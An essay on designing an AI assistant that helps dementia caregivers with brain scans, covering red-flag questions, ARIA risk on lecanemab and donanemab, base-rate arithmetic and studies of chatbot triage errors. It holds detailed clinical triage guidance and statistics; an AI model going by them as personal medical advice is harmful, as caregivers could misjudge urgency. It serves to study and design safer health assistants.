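The assistant should ask "Is he much more confused than he was two days ago?" rather than "Is he confused?", because almost anyone using a dementia assistant could answer yes to the second question. A sudden change can be a sign of delirium, a treatable state of confusion. According to the Alzheimer's Society's *Delirium*, it develops over one or two days and can vary from hour to hour. Doctors depend on somebody noticing that the person isn't themselves.

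The NHS lists urinary infections, some prescription medicines, low blood sugar, stroke and head injury among the common causes of sudden confusion. A brain scan wouldn't normally show a urinary infection or a reaction to a new medicine.

Doctors call new trouble with speech, strength or vision a focal neurological deficit. Caregivers shouldn't have to know that phrase, so an assistant could instead use the examples in Primary Care Notebook's *Head injury*, such as problems understanding, speaking, reading or writing, loss of balance, and problems walking. The RCP's *Algorithm for selecting people 16 and over for a CT head scan* calls for a CT scan within an hour when a patient in hospital has such a deficit after a head injury.

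Some of NICE's warning signs are hard to judge in a person with dementia, who may have been forgetful and easily distracted before the injury. NICE tells clinicians to establish how alert the person was beforehand. It also tells helpline staff to refer someone to hospital if the staff have continuing concerns about the diagnosis. A developer can copy that rule by having the assistant treat a caregiver's "not sure" about a warning sign as a yes.

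### Warning signs during amyloid-clearing treatment

Lecanemab (sold as Leqembi) and donanemab (Kisunla) remove amyloid from the brain in early Alzheimer's. Both can cause amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), areas of swelling or bleeding that show up on an MRI.

Most people with ARIA have no symptoms. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for lecanemab describes a trial in which 21 percent of the 898 patients on the drug had ARIA, compared with 9 percent on placebo. Only 3 percent of the treated patients had symptoms from it, and 0.7 percent had serious symptoms. Brain bleeds more than a centimetre across occurred in 0.7 percent of the treated patients, possibly including some of those with serious symptoms, compared with 0.1 percent on placebo.

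The risk is greatest early in treatment. In 2025 the FDA reviewed 101 serious cases of swelling, 65 of which occurred before the fifth infusion, in roughly the first two months. It also reviewed six deaths, and five of those patients had developed symptoms within eight days of their latest infusion.

An assistant can't recognise these emergencies unless it asks about the drug. A headache with some nausea is usually no reason to go to hospital, but in someone who had a third infusion of lecanemab last week it warrants an immediate call to the prescriber and probably an urgent MRI. The Medical Letter, a drug publication for prescribers, gives the same advice for donanemab.

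The caregiver should also tell the ambulance crew about the drug. Swelling from lecanemab can look like a stroke, and the FDA tells doctors to consider that possibility before giving clot-dissolving treatment. Lilly's *Safety Summary With Warnings* advises people on donanemab to carry information about the drug for the same reason. In Britain, they receive emc's *Patient Alert Card* (2025), which has a space for the prescriber's 24-hour number. If the assistant reminds the caregiver to take the card, that could affect the treatment.

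### What the image seems to show

Bleeding, a mass and a large recent stroke are the findings most likely to need fast action, but the guidance on such findings is for doctors who already have a radiologist's reading. In its head injury guideline, NICE asks for a provisional written report within an hour of the CT scan and tells doctors to discuss any new, surgically significant abnormality with a neurosurgeon. Local neurosurgical centres define "surgically significant". The guideline doesn't cover a tumour or stroke found on a memory clinic's MRI, or what a relative should do about a worrying image.

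The response times suggested here for image findings are therefore a judgment based on those hospital rules. If a radiologist's report mentions new bleeding, a mass or a recent stroke and the family hasn't heard from the clinical team, the assistant should tell them to phone the team that day. If they can't reach anyone and the report mentions bleeding or a large recent stroke, they should go to the emergency department.

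If the model detects a possible problem on a scan that nobody has reported yet, and the person seems well, a phone call the same day is still reasonable. The assistant could write, "I can't read scans reliably, but a radiologist should look at this one today. Please ring the department that took it and ask whether there is a report." This avoids naming a finding that may not exist. A developer who bars the assistant from describing unreported scans could still have the model check them in the background and use the result only to prompt this call.

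The date of the scan also matters. A large stroke that was recent at the time of the scan may be two years old when a son finds the disc, and the hospital may have treated it long ago.

Patients on lecanemab have a monitoring MRI shortly before the third, fifth, seventh and fourteenth infusions, and the FDA wants it reviewed before the infusion goes ahead. If the MRI shows moderate or severe swelling, the doctor should suspend treatment even if the patient feels fine. When a caregiver uploads one of these scans, the assistant should not say whether it shows swelling, and should ask her to confirm that the prescriber has reviewed it.

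### Questions first, then the scan

Suppose a daughter uploads one slice of her father's MRI and types, "What does this show?" Before the model analyses the picture, the page should ask her four questions:

1. Has he suddenly become more confused, or had a seizure or new trouble with speaking, seeing, walking or strength?
2. Has he fallen or hit his head recently?
3. Is he being treated with Leqembi or Kisunla, and if so, has he had any new symptoms, even a headache?
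4. When was the scan taken, and has a doctor given you the result?

When deciding whether to send someone to urgent care, the assistant should consider symptoms before the scan, because a scan can't show anything that happened after it was taken. For example, an MRI from last week can't show a stroke that began this morning.

Normal test results can also keep a model from responding properly to a dangerous symptom. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's health service a case of a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal test results, even though such results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. Sudden confusion is also still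 urgent when a brain scan is unremarkable. Nobody has shown that a scan would have the same effect on a model, but asking about symptoms first reduces the risk.

The order in which a caregiver mentions things may also matter. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models on step-by-step emergency-department interviews and found that the models stuck to the first complaint and made poor use of later information. If the daughter's first message is about a scan, the assistant may give too little weight to a fall she mentions three messages later.

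If a caregiver reports a red-flag symptom, the assistant should state the action and its urgency in the first sentence and leave explaining the scan for later. For example, it could say, "Call 999 now. New trouble speaking needs emergency care, whatever the scan shows. Stay with him, and tell the crew that he takes Leqembi." The emergency number would depend on the country.

Sending people to urgent care for certain symptoms "whatever the scan shows" follows hospital practice. After a head injury, NICE tells doctors to discuss certain patients with a neurosurgeon "regardless of imaging", including those with unexplained confusion lasting more than four hours, worsening neurological signs or a seizure without full recovery. Since these symptoms call for a neurosurgeon's advice even after a radiologist has read the CT, an assistant shouldn't dismiss them because one slice looks normal to it.

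If the daughter's father has no new symptoms and a clinician has already reported the scan, the assistant should explain the report. It can suggest questions for the next appointment and add that a sudden change would still need urgent care. The radiologist saw far more than one slice, so the assistant shouldn't add findings of its own. If the daughter is worried about something the report doesn't mention, she can ask the doctor whether the radiologist considered it.

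### Why a printed list isn't enough

A fixed list of red flags under every answer would have filled the gap in AgenticAD's two scan analyses, but the caregiver would have to work out which warnings apply to the person she cares for. That can be hard, because a list long enough to cover everyone includes many warnings that don't apply to that person. "Headache" belongs on the list for someone taking lecanemab but would needlessly frighten most other families. "Confusion" describes half the people whose relatives use the page.

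Hua and colleagues give an example of how a long list can make the next step hard to find. In May 2026 they told ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" It first advised sitting down and sipping water, then listed about a dozen symptoms that would justify calling 911, followed by common causes. It asked whether the user could walk steadily or had slurred speech only at the end. The researchers thought it should have asked for the missing information first, with a brief safety precaution, because a dizzy person may not read to the end.

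People may also stop reading a warning that never changes. Hua and colleagues cite research on alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many low-value alerts start to override them. A caregiver who sees the same list of ten symptoms below an explanation of the word "hippocampus" will probably skip the list next time.

To match escalation to the case, the assistant uses the caregiver's answers to choose one action and puts it at the top of its response. AgenticAD's care-planning agent already does something like this. Its follow-up plans distinguish between calling a clinician and seeking emergency care, based on symptoms such as acute confusion and injuries from falls. Matching fails if the caregiver forgets to mention a fall or the software misreads her reply, so the response should still include a short fixed list at the bottom as a backup.

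### Misses and false alarms in 1,000 uploads

Even a fairly accurate assistant will raise many false alarms if few uploads are urgent. Sensitivity is the share of urgent cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 uploads are urgent, sensitivity is 80 percent and specificity is 90 percent:

- urgent cases caught: 20 × 0.80 = 16
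- urgent cases missed: 20 − 16 = 4
- false alarms: 980 × 0.10 = 98
- share of alerts that are right: 16 / (16 + 98) = 14 percent

Six out of seven families who receive an alert would therefore have no emergency. The 80 percent figure is also optimistic for a general model reading the image.

A developer can change the threshold, which is how much evidence the assistant needs before it raises an alert. The values in the first and last rows of this table are invented but plausible.

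| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 95% | 12 | 8 | 49 | 20% |
| Medium | 80% | 90% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Low | 95% | 70% | 19 | 1 | 294 | 6% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches four more urgent cases but adds 49 false alarms, or about 12 per extra case. Lowering it again to low catches three more but adds 196 false alarms, or about 65 per extra case.

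Whether the alert is worthwhile depends on what it asks people to do. Catching one brain haemorrhage may justify sixty-five unnecessary phone calls to a clinic, but that many unnecessary ambulance trips are much harder to justify, especially as a night in a crowded emergency department can be very distressing for someone with dementia.

The same arithmetic supports treating symptoms and images differently. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 caregivers report a sudden change, and these include 15 of the 20 urgent cases. If the assistant sends all 50 to urgent care without analysing their scans, 30 percent of those alerts are right. The other 950 uploads include five urgent cases. An image check with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity would catch four of them and raise about 95 false alarms, so only 4 percent of its alerts would be right. The assistant can therefore reasonably suggest an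 ambulance when a caregiver reports a sudden symptom, but should suggest a phone call when the only sign is an unconfirmed image finding in someone who seems well.

### How well chatbots judge urgency

Researchers have tested how well chatbots triage, or judge how soon someone needs care. The tests described here used written symptoms, not scans, so they are most relevant to the symptom questions.

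Reis and colleagues sorted 227 real patient questions into 77 of low urgency, 110 of intermediate urgency and 40 of high urgency. They graded four models' answers on a five-point scale that ran from no disclaimer or referral to an urgent referral. All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent questions. Of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions, only four lacked a clear instruction to see a professional.

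The models were less consistent about how soon users should seek care. GPT-4o gave 23 urgent referrals in total, two of them for low-urgency questions, so at least 19 of its 40 answers to high-urgency questions didn't tell the user to hurry. Some of those answers may have been acceptable, since the high-urgency category included cases that needed a "timely" visit. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 87 urgent referrals, nine of them for low-urgency questions. Only one of the 40 high-urgency questions was neurological, and the researchers didn't check whether the medical advice was correct.

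The most widely cited result comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT Health in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a comment such as "My friend said it's nothing serious." For each of the 960 messages, the chatbot had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

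It chose too low a level in 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (51.6 percent). It chose too high a level in 64.8 percent of answers about clearly non-urgent cases, but never sent those patients to the emergency department. In borderline cases, the advice changed in 3.3 percent of answers without a comment from friends or family and in 13.3 percent with one. Caregivers often make such comments ("My brother says Dad is always like this"), so an assistant should ask what has changed and give little weight to what the family thinks the change means.

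The 51.6 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general. It comes from 64 answers about only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 answers about textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health never chose too low a level. That result is more encouraging for a dementia assistant, though a textbook stroke is easier to recognise than delirium in someone who was already confused.

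The answer format also affected the result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six newer models the same emergency cases. The share of answers scored as not urgent enough was 17 percent with the original prompt, 50 percent when the models replied in ordinary prose to a patient-style message, and 21 percent when they replied to that message with a single letter. Every prose answer scored as not urgent enough still advised care within 24 to 48 hours, and most told the patient to go to the emergency department under certain conditions. A clinician who reviewed two of these answers considered both safe.

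Conditional advice can work if the caregiver can check the condition. She can see whether her father is walking steadily, so she can act on "go now if he can't walk steadily." But "go now if he has chest pain" may not help if he can no longer describe pain.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tried instructing the models to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient needs care. GPT-5.3 Instant then reached 90.0 percent accuracy and GPT-5.4 reached 88.3 percent. These were the two best results in the study, but each came from a single run. The distinction is particularly useful in dementia because Alzheimer's is very serious but rarely needs care the same night, while a urinary infection that causes sudden confusion is treatable and needs care right away.

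### Newer models

Hua and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the threshold. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. The test revealed each patient's situation in up to three stages, and at each stage the right answer was to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, an ordinary appointment or urgent care. The table shows results for four models given a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The last three columns apply their error rates to the hypothetical 1,000 uploads.

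| Model | Urgent cases missed | False urgent alarms | Missed, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 16.5% | 2 | 162 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 8.3% | 3 | 81 | 18% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 19.6% | 6.4% | 4 | 63 | 20% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 56.9% | 0.5% | 11 | 5 | 64% |

HuatuoGPT-o1, a model with medical training, had the highest share of correct alerts but missed more than half of the emergencies. A developer who looked only at that share would choose the most dangerous model in the table. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is less meaningful, because they missed five and seven of only 51 urgent cases.

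The short instruction reduced GPT-5.5's missed emergencies from 15.7 to 9.8 percent but raised Gemini Flash Lite's from 5.9 to 19.6 percent. A developer who adds "be safe and concise" to a prompt would therefore have to test whether it makes the assistant miss more emergencies.

The models did worst when the right response was a request for more information. Their answers included one 19.0 percent of the time without the instruction and 33.5 percent with it. This is a good reason to put the four questions on the web page, so the model can't skip them.

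Results also vary with the illness. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 test on breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8 percent of its answers to high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16 percent and Grok 4.1 in 22 percent. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to the emergency department, including one with a stroke or mini-stroke. Five cases are too few to establish a low error rate, but the result agrees with Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding on textbook emergencies.

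Developers can't rely on a model's stated confidence to catch the remaining errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), each chatbot rated its confidence along with its advice. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time. A rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have missed all 23.

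## When a scan reading falsely reassures or alarms

Most families who upload a brain scan have no emergency and want to know whether the scan looks normal. An answer of "normal" can falsely reassure them, leading them to believe that nothing is wrong when nobody has shown that, while "abnormal" can frighten them over changes that are common at the patient's age.

### Why a normal scan doesn't rule out dementia

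In its dementia guideline, NICE tells doctors not to rule out Alzheimer's based on a CT or MRI alone. It also tells them not to rule out frontotemporal dementia based on scans alone, even when these include scans of blood flow or metabolism, or dementia with Lewy bodies solely because a specialised tracer scan is normal. NICE still recommends a CT or MRI for most people with suspected dementia, to look for reversible causes and help identify the type.

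Early disease may cause very little visible shrinkage. *A new age-related cutoff of medial temporal atrophy scale on MRI* compared people with normal cognition and people with mild cognitive impairment that affected memory. The visual score for shrinkage around the hippocampus distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.60, where 0.50 is chance.

Measuring the hippocampus helps predict who will develop Alzheimer's dementia, but it misclassifies many people. Cochrane's *How accurate is magnetic resonance imaging for the early diagnosis of dementia* pooled studies that scanned people with mild cognitive impairment and followed them, usually for two or three years. If 300 of 1,000 people with mild cognitive impairment go on to develop Alzheimer's dementia, hippocampal volume would miss 81 of them and wrongly flag 203 of the other 700. A normal volume would therefore lower a person's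 risk from 30 to 14 percent (81 / 578), and only about half of the people with an abnormal volume would develop Alzheimer's dementia (219 / 422). Most of the studies were of poor quality, so these figures are uncertain.

Some people with dementia have little brain shrinkage. Ferreira, Nordberg and Westman (2020), in *Biological subtypes of Alzheimer disease*, estimated that 15 percent of people with Alzheimer's have minimal atrophy and that in another 17 percent the disease largely spares the hippocampus. *MRI-assessed atrophy subtypes in Alzheimer’s disease and the cognitive reserve hypothesis* reports similar shares, 13 and 15 percent, among 123 memory-clinic patients with mild Alzheimer's. Over two years, those with minimal atrophy declined as fast as the others, despite their normal-looking scans.

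Lewy body dementia is even harder to see on a scan. For *MRI visual rating scales in the diagnosis of dementia* (2016), Harper, Fumagalli and colleagues asked six dementia experts to read 80 MRI scans, telling them only each person's age. Examination of brain tissue had confirmed the patients' diagnoses, nearly always after death. The experts distinguished 92 percent of the Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, but only 49 percent of those with Lewy body dementia.

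An MRI may contain more information than experts can see. Spichak describes an algorithm that uses MRI data on how fluid moves through the brain. In a test on just over 70 scans, it distinguished Lewy body dementia from Alzheimer's 99 percent of the time. The Lewy body patients had all tested negative for amyloid, which made them easier to distinguish from Alzheimer's patients than many patients seen in practice would be. A chatbot given a screenshot of an ordinary MRI doesn't have these fluid measurements.

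A single slice may also miss the shrinkage. Harper and colleagues' raters could scroll through the whole brain in three directions, and they had to combine views of four regions from all three directions to score shrinkage towards the back of the brain. Hippocampal-sparing Alzheimer's mainly affects areas outside the hippocampus, so a caregiver who uploads one good slice through the hippocampus could be correctly told that it looks normal even though the person's full scan is plainly abnormal.

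### Why shrinkage and white spots don't establish it

Claus, Staekenborg and colleagues (2017), in *Practical use of visual medial temporal lobe atrophy cut-off scores*, compared the CT scans of 832 people with Alzheimer's and 333 people who had complained of memory or thinking problems but scored normally on every test. Shrinkage around the hippocampus increased with age at about the same rate in both groups. Among people with normal test results, 74 percent of those aged 75 to 84 and 28 of the 32 over 85 had an average Scheltens grade of at least 1 out of 4.

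Claus and colleagues therefore suggest a different cut-off for each age group. They average the left and right grades and count an average as abnormal if it is at least 1.0 in people under 65, 1.5 in people aged 65 to 74, and 2.0 in people aged 75 or older.

The 76-year-old man's report gives a grade of 2 on the left and 1 on the right, an average of 1.5. That would be abnormal at 70 but isn't at 76. An assistant that receives only a picture can't determine which cut-off applies, and if it tells his son "the scan shows shrinkage", it will probably alarm the son over an ordinary result. The result doesn't rule out Alzheimer's either, because 26 percent of the Alzheimer's patients in the man's age group also fell below the cut-off.

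White-matter changes are even more common. De Leeuw, de Groot and colleagues scanned 1,077 people aged 60 to 90 from the general population and found that only 5 percent had none (*Prevalence of cerebral white matter lesions in elderly people*, 2001). *Cerebral white matter hyperintensity volumes* (2024) pooled data on 14,876 people without dementia. The volume of these changes increased with age but varied widely between people of the same age.

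A large amount of damage can still matter. The man's Fazekas grade of 2 is abnormal for someone over 65 under the cut-offs in *Structural imaging findings on non-enhanced computed tomography are severely underreported* (Håkansson, Torisson and colleagues, 2019). But the grade doesn't show that he has vascular dementia, and NICE tells doctors not to make that diagnosis from the amount of damage alone.

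### How far a reading should change the odds

Suppose a doctor takes a man's history, tests his memory, and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he has Alzheimer's. Of 100 people like him, 60 have the disease and 40 don't. A scan with 70 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity will come back normal for 18 of the 60 and 32 of the 40. Of those 50 people with normal results, 18 have Alzheimer's, so the man's chance of having it after a normal result is still 36 percent.

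Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any starting chance *p*:

chance after a normal reading = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) / [*p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

= 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.50 = 36 percent

Now suppose an assistant's reading has 50 percent sensitivity and 60 percent specificity. These figures are hypothetical but plausible, given how badly general models have done on brain scans. After "looks normal", the chance that the person has the condition is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.24), or 56 percent. The family may feel enormous relief, but a program that replied "looks normal" to every upload without processing the image would leave the chance at 60 percent, only four percentage points higher.

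The table applies the same 60 percent starting chance to published results for human readers.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance of Alzheimer's after a normal reading | After an abnormal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical test | 70% | 80% | 36% | 84% |
| Hypothetical assistant | 50% | 60% | 56% | 65% |
| Claus and colleagues, ages 65–74 | 73.7% | 84.6% | 32% | 88% |
| Claus and colleagues, ages 75–84 | 73.7% | 76.2% | 34% | 82% |
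| Claus and colleagues, 85 and over | 84.0% | 62.5% | 28% | 77% |
| Harper and colleagues, Alzheimer's or healthy | 92% | 86% | 12% | 91% |
| Harper and colleagues, Alzheimer's or another dementia | 67% | 69% | 42% | 76% |

The hypothetical test's accuracy is close to what Claus and colleagues found for people aged 65 to 84. Their figures may be slightly too high, because they chose the cut-offs and measured accuracy on the same patients. The specificity for people over 85 is also uncertain, because it comes from only 32 people without Alzheimer's.

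Harper and colleagues' 92 and 86 percent look much better, but their experts had an easier task. The Alzheimer's patients were 61 on average and had been ill for nearly four years, and the comparison group was healthy. Memory clinic patients who don't have Alzheimer's may well have another brain disease. When the experts had to distinguish Alzheimer's from Lewy body and frontotemporal disease, their accuracy fell to the figures in the last row. In that row, a "normal" reading means only that the scan pointed to one of the other two diseases.

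The 36 percent is only the chance of Alzheimer's. The remaining 64 percent includes people with other dementias, so a family who reads it as the chance that he is healthy will be too optimistic.

The calculation also assumes that the doctor arrived at 60 percent before seeing the scan. If the doctor has already taken the radiologist's report into account, the assistant's reading of one slice from the same scan adds almost no information, and the family should stay at 60 percent whatever the assistant says.

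### What false reassurance could cost

In at least one documented case, a patient relied on a wrong ChatGPT diagnosis and got treatment late for a transient ischaemic attack, often called a mini-stroke (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024, *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*). The patient had asked about symptoms, not a scan. None of the eleven studies in Adiniaev and colleagues' review followed a language model in real clinical use, so they couldn't have detected this kind of harm. Harm from a chatbot's reading of a dementia scan is therefore plausible but undocumented.

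The most likely harm is that a family puts off or cancels an appointment. *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms*, an interview study, suggests how this could happen. Patients often said that an earlier all-clear had given them a false sense of security when new symptoms appeared months or even years later. Some thought they should disregard what they felt because their tests had been normal.

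The focus-group findings in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result* were less worrying. Participants said a negative result might make them wait a little, but they would still see a doctor if symptoms persisted. However, they were predicting their own behaviour, while the interviewed patients were explaining actual delays. Waiting to see whether symptoms persist is also a poor rule for dementia, because dementia usually worsens so gradually that no particular week seems like the time to call, and the person who has it may not notice.

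A delay is most harmful if the cause is treatable, as with a chronic subdural haematoma, a slow bleed between the skull and the brain. *Chronic Subdural Hematoma as a Potentially Reversible Cause* (Kuczyński, Sowa and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 45 percent of patients have cognitive problems at diagnosis. In four studies that used cognitive tests, the share with impairment fell from 61 percent before treatment to 18 percent after surgery. Many of the tests after surgery took place within two weeks, and other studies found lasting problems, so recovery is often incomplete.

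Families can easily miss the cause. In one geriatric department, only 37 percent of patients with such a bleed had a recorded head injury. *Organized chronic subdural hematoma with cognitive impairment* describes a 58-year-old man with a month of memory problems and no known injury, whose CT scan showed a subdural mass over much of the right side of his brain.

An assistant could miss such a bleed by mistaking it for atrophy or by calling the scan normal. *Role of neuroimaging in multidisciplinary approach towards Non-Alzheimer's dementia* explains that an old subdural collection often looks dark on CT. The fluid around a shrunken brain does too, so a model might mistake the collection for that fluid and describe ordinary atrophy. The review also shows the scan of a 73-year-old man with collections on both sides, which had squeezed the brain's grooves and ventricles. A model that checked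 only for wide grooves and large ventricles would find neither and could call the scan normal.

Normal pressure hydrocephalus carries a similar risk because it enlarges the ventricles, as ordinary brain shrinkage also does. If an assistant tells a family that large ventricles are "typical for his age", they may not ask about this treatable condition.

These errors would rarely matter after a radiologist has read the scan. *Neuroimaging in a memory assessment service* reports that between 1 and 10 percent of dementia scans, or possibly fewer, reveal a potentially treatable cause. Kuczyński and colleagues note that a chronic subdural bleed is usually easy to identify on a scan, but that deciding whom to scan is hard. The danger is therefore greatest when no radiologist has read the scan yet, or when the bleed began after it. A family who remembers that "the scan was normal" last autumn may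 not ask for another when the patient becomes confused after a fall in March.

False reassurance could also keep someone from getting treatment. Lecanemab and donanemab are for early Alzheimer's, so a year's delay could leave a person too ill to start. Doctors also need a test that confirms amyloid before prescribing them, as Adiniaev and colleagues point out. An ordinary MRI that looks normal doesn't show whether amyloid is present. Even families who don't want these drugs could lose time to plan, which Cochrane lists among the harms of a missed diagnosis.

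### What a false alarm could cost

A false alarm can cause immediate fear. A daughter who reads that her father has "moderate hippocampal atrophy" might cut her working hours, press him to stop driving or start looking for a care home. Cochrane warns that people with a false positive suffer because they wrongly expect a diagnosis. That warning is about MRI in general, and harm from a chatbot's false alarm is again plausible but undocumented.

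A false alarm can also lead to needless tests. NICE advises doctors to consider further tests, such as a PET scan or a spinal-fluid test, only if they would help identify the type of dementia and knowing the type would change the person's care. A worried family might push for them anyway. NICE also warns that false positives on the spinal-fluid test become more likely with age. A chatbot's mistake could therefore lead an 85-year-old to have a needle inserted in their back, and a false positive could then seem to confirm the mistake.

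Whether false reassurance or a false alarm is worse depends on why the person had the scan. Someone with worsening memory should see a doctor anyway, so a false alarm does little harm if it only brings the appointment forward. False reassurance might lead the family to cancel the appointment.

An abnormal reading is more likely to be a false alarm in a person without symptoms. Suppose a woman with no memory complaints has a scan after a fall, and her chance of having Alzheimer's is 5 percent. If the hypothetical assistant calls her scan abnormal, that chance rises to only 6 percent (0.025 / 0.405). Of every 100 people like her whose scans it called abnormal, about 94 would be frightened about a disease they don't have.

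### What "no obvious abnormality" leaves out

An assistant can write "There is no obvious abnormality" without breaking a rule against diagnosing, because the sentence doesn't name a disease. But it may still persuade a family that their relative doesn't have dementia. A radiologist would understand "obvious" as a warning that subtle changes are possible, while a son may remember only "no abnormality". He also can't tell from the sentence that the reading was based on one slice, without any measurements or his father's age.

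Omissions in radiology reports create a similar problem. Håkansson and colleagues examined the reports on 197 CT scans of people with memory complaints, none of whom had dementia. Seventy percent of the reports didn't mention whether there was shrinkage around the hippocampus. Radiologists had described abnormal shrinkage in only 4 people (2 percent), but a neuroradiologist who reread the scans with a rating scale found it in 38 (19 percent).

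The second figure depends on one reader and on the chosen cut-offs. But those 38 people did worse on a word-recall test, so the shrinkage probably wasn't trivial. Torisson, van Westen and colleagues (2015), in *Medial temporal lobe atrophy is underreported and may have important clinical correlates*, suggest that one reason for such omissions in hospital patients is that doctors often order the scan to rule out something obvious, such as a haemorrhage.

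If an assistant summarises one of these reports as "no shrinkage", it adds a finding that the radiologist didn't make. The assistant should separate what the radiologist looked for and didn't find from what the report doesn't mention.

*Imaging biomarkers of dementia* recommends that radiologists routinely score shrinkage around the hippocampus, shrinkage of the whole cortex and white-matter change. An assistant could tell the family which of these three items the report covers.

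| What the caregiver uploads | Wording that reassures too much | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| One slice, with no report | "There is no obvious abnormality in this image." | "This is one slice of a much larger scan. I haven't assessed the rest, measured anything or compared it with other people his age. It can't tell you whether he has dementia." |
| A report that finds no mass or bleeding and doesn't mention the hippocampus | "The scan was clear." | "The radiologist found no mass or bleeding. The report doesn't mention the hippocampus, so we don't know whether it has shrunk. You could ask his doctor." |
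| A report that calls the scan normal for his age | "The scan is normal, so you can relax." | "The radiologist considered the scan normal for his age. Some people with dementia have scans like this, so his doctor still needs to look into the memory problems." |
| A report of mild shrinkage in a 76-year-old | "It's just normal ageing." | "Mild shrinkage is common at 76, both with and without dementia. The scan alone can't show which applies to him." |

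A developer can check such wording by imagining that the man turns out to have Lewy body dementia, then asking whether the sentence would still be true and whether the family would have known from it that this was possible. "No obvious abnormality" could still be true, but the family would have had no warning. The better versions pass both tests, but they are only suggestions, and a developer would need to find out what caregivers understand from them.

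### Whether to comment on normality at all

General models make errors when they describe scans, which is one reason to bar the assistant from calling any scan normal or abnormal on its own reading. The Bayes calculation gives another, because a reading that lowers the chance only from 60 to 56 percent isn't worth the risk that a family cancels an appointment.

The rule works only if the assistant applies it to every image. If it flags scans that look abnormal and declines to comment on the rest, regular users will learn that "I can't comment" means "looks normal". The assistant would reveal the same information if it used a hidden check to decide which families to tell to phone the hospital. The simplest solution is to tell everyone with an unreported scan to ask the department for the report, whatever the model detects.

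The main objection is that the rule withholds comfort from people who may wait weeks for a result. A refusal can also frighten a caregiver, who may conclude that the assistant saw something terrible and won't tell her. The assistant can reduce that fear by explaining, before she uploads anything, that it never judges whether a scan is normal.

No rule in one product can stop a caregiver from asking a general chatbot about the scan, and the chatbot may answer. But a second unreliable reading from the assistant wouldn't help her, and if the two readings agreed, she might take the agreement as confirmation.

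The rule shouldn't cover the radiologist's findings, so the assistant should still tell the family the scan is "normal for age" if the report says so. It can also say that nearly everyone over 60 has some white-matter change, because that reassurance comes from population studies and doesn't depend on the model reading the scan correctly.

A normal reading would be worth passing on if an assistant could read the full scans of ordinary memory-clinic patients as well as the experts in Harper and colleagues' study. The assistant would still have to tell the family to keep the appointment, however. Even with the experts' best figures, among people who had a 60 percent chance of Alzheimer's before the reading, about one in eight of those with a normal result would have the disease.

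## How caregivers understand and trust the answers

A relative who asks an assistant about a brain scan usually can't check the answer, and often has nobody to ask. For example, a woman might upload a slice of her mother's MRI five weeks before a memory clinic appointment, and the assistant might reply that the left hippocampus looks small.

Some people turn to chatbots because a professional is hard to reach. In a 2026 poll by KFF, one in five people who used AI for health gave trouble getting or affording care as a reason. Pew Research Center found that 29 percent of US chatbot users ask for help deciding whether to see a doctor or other professional. Wrong advice about whether to see a doctor is especially hard to correct, because the doctor who could catch the mistake may never hear about it.

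Nobody seems to have studied how caregivers react when a general chatbot interprets a dementia scan. The closest experiments used written medical answers and simplified radiology reports. The studies of dementia caregivers used text conversations, mostly with small models or models from 2024 or earlier.

### Reliance and accuracy

Overtrust means relying on an answer more than its accuracy warrants. A caregiver overtrusts a random guess about the hippocampus by giving it even moderate weight, but can rely completely on a correct explanation of the word "atrophy" without overtrusting it.

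The table uses invented numbers to show the difference. A hundred caregivers each receive one statement about a scan, and 60 of the statements are right.

| How the caregivers respond | Right statements they rely on (of 60) | Wrong statements they rely on (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| They rely on 80 percent of statements, right or wrong | 48 | 32 |
| They rely on 40 percent of statements, right or wrong | 24 | 16 |
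| They can usually tell which statements are sound | 54 | 4 |

A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" can at best move caregivers from the first row to the second, which halves both the number who are misled and the number who are helped. To reach the third row, they need information that helps them tell sound statements from unsound ones, such as whether a sentence comes from a radiologist's report or only from the model's reading of the scan.

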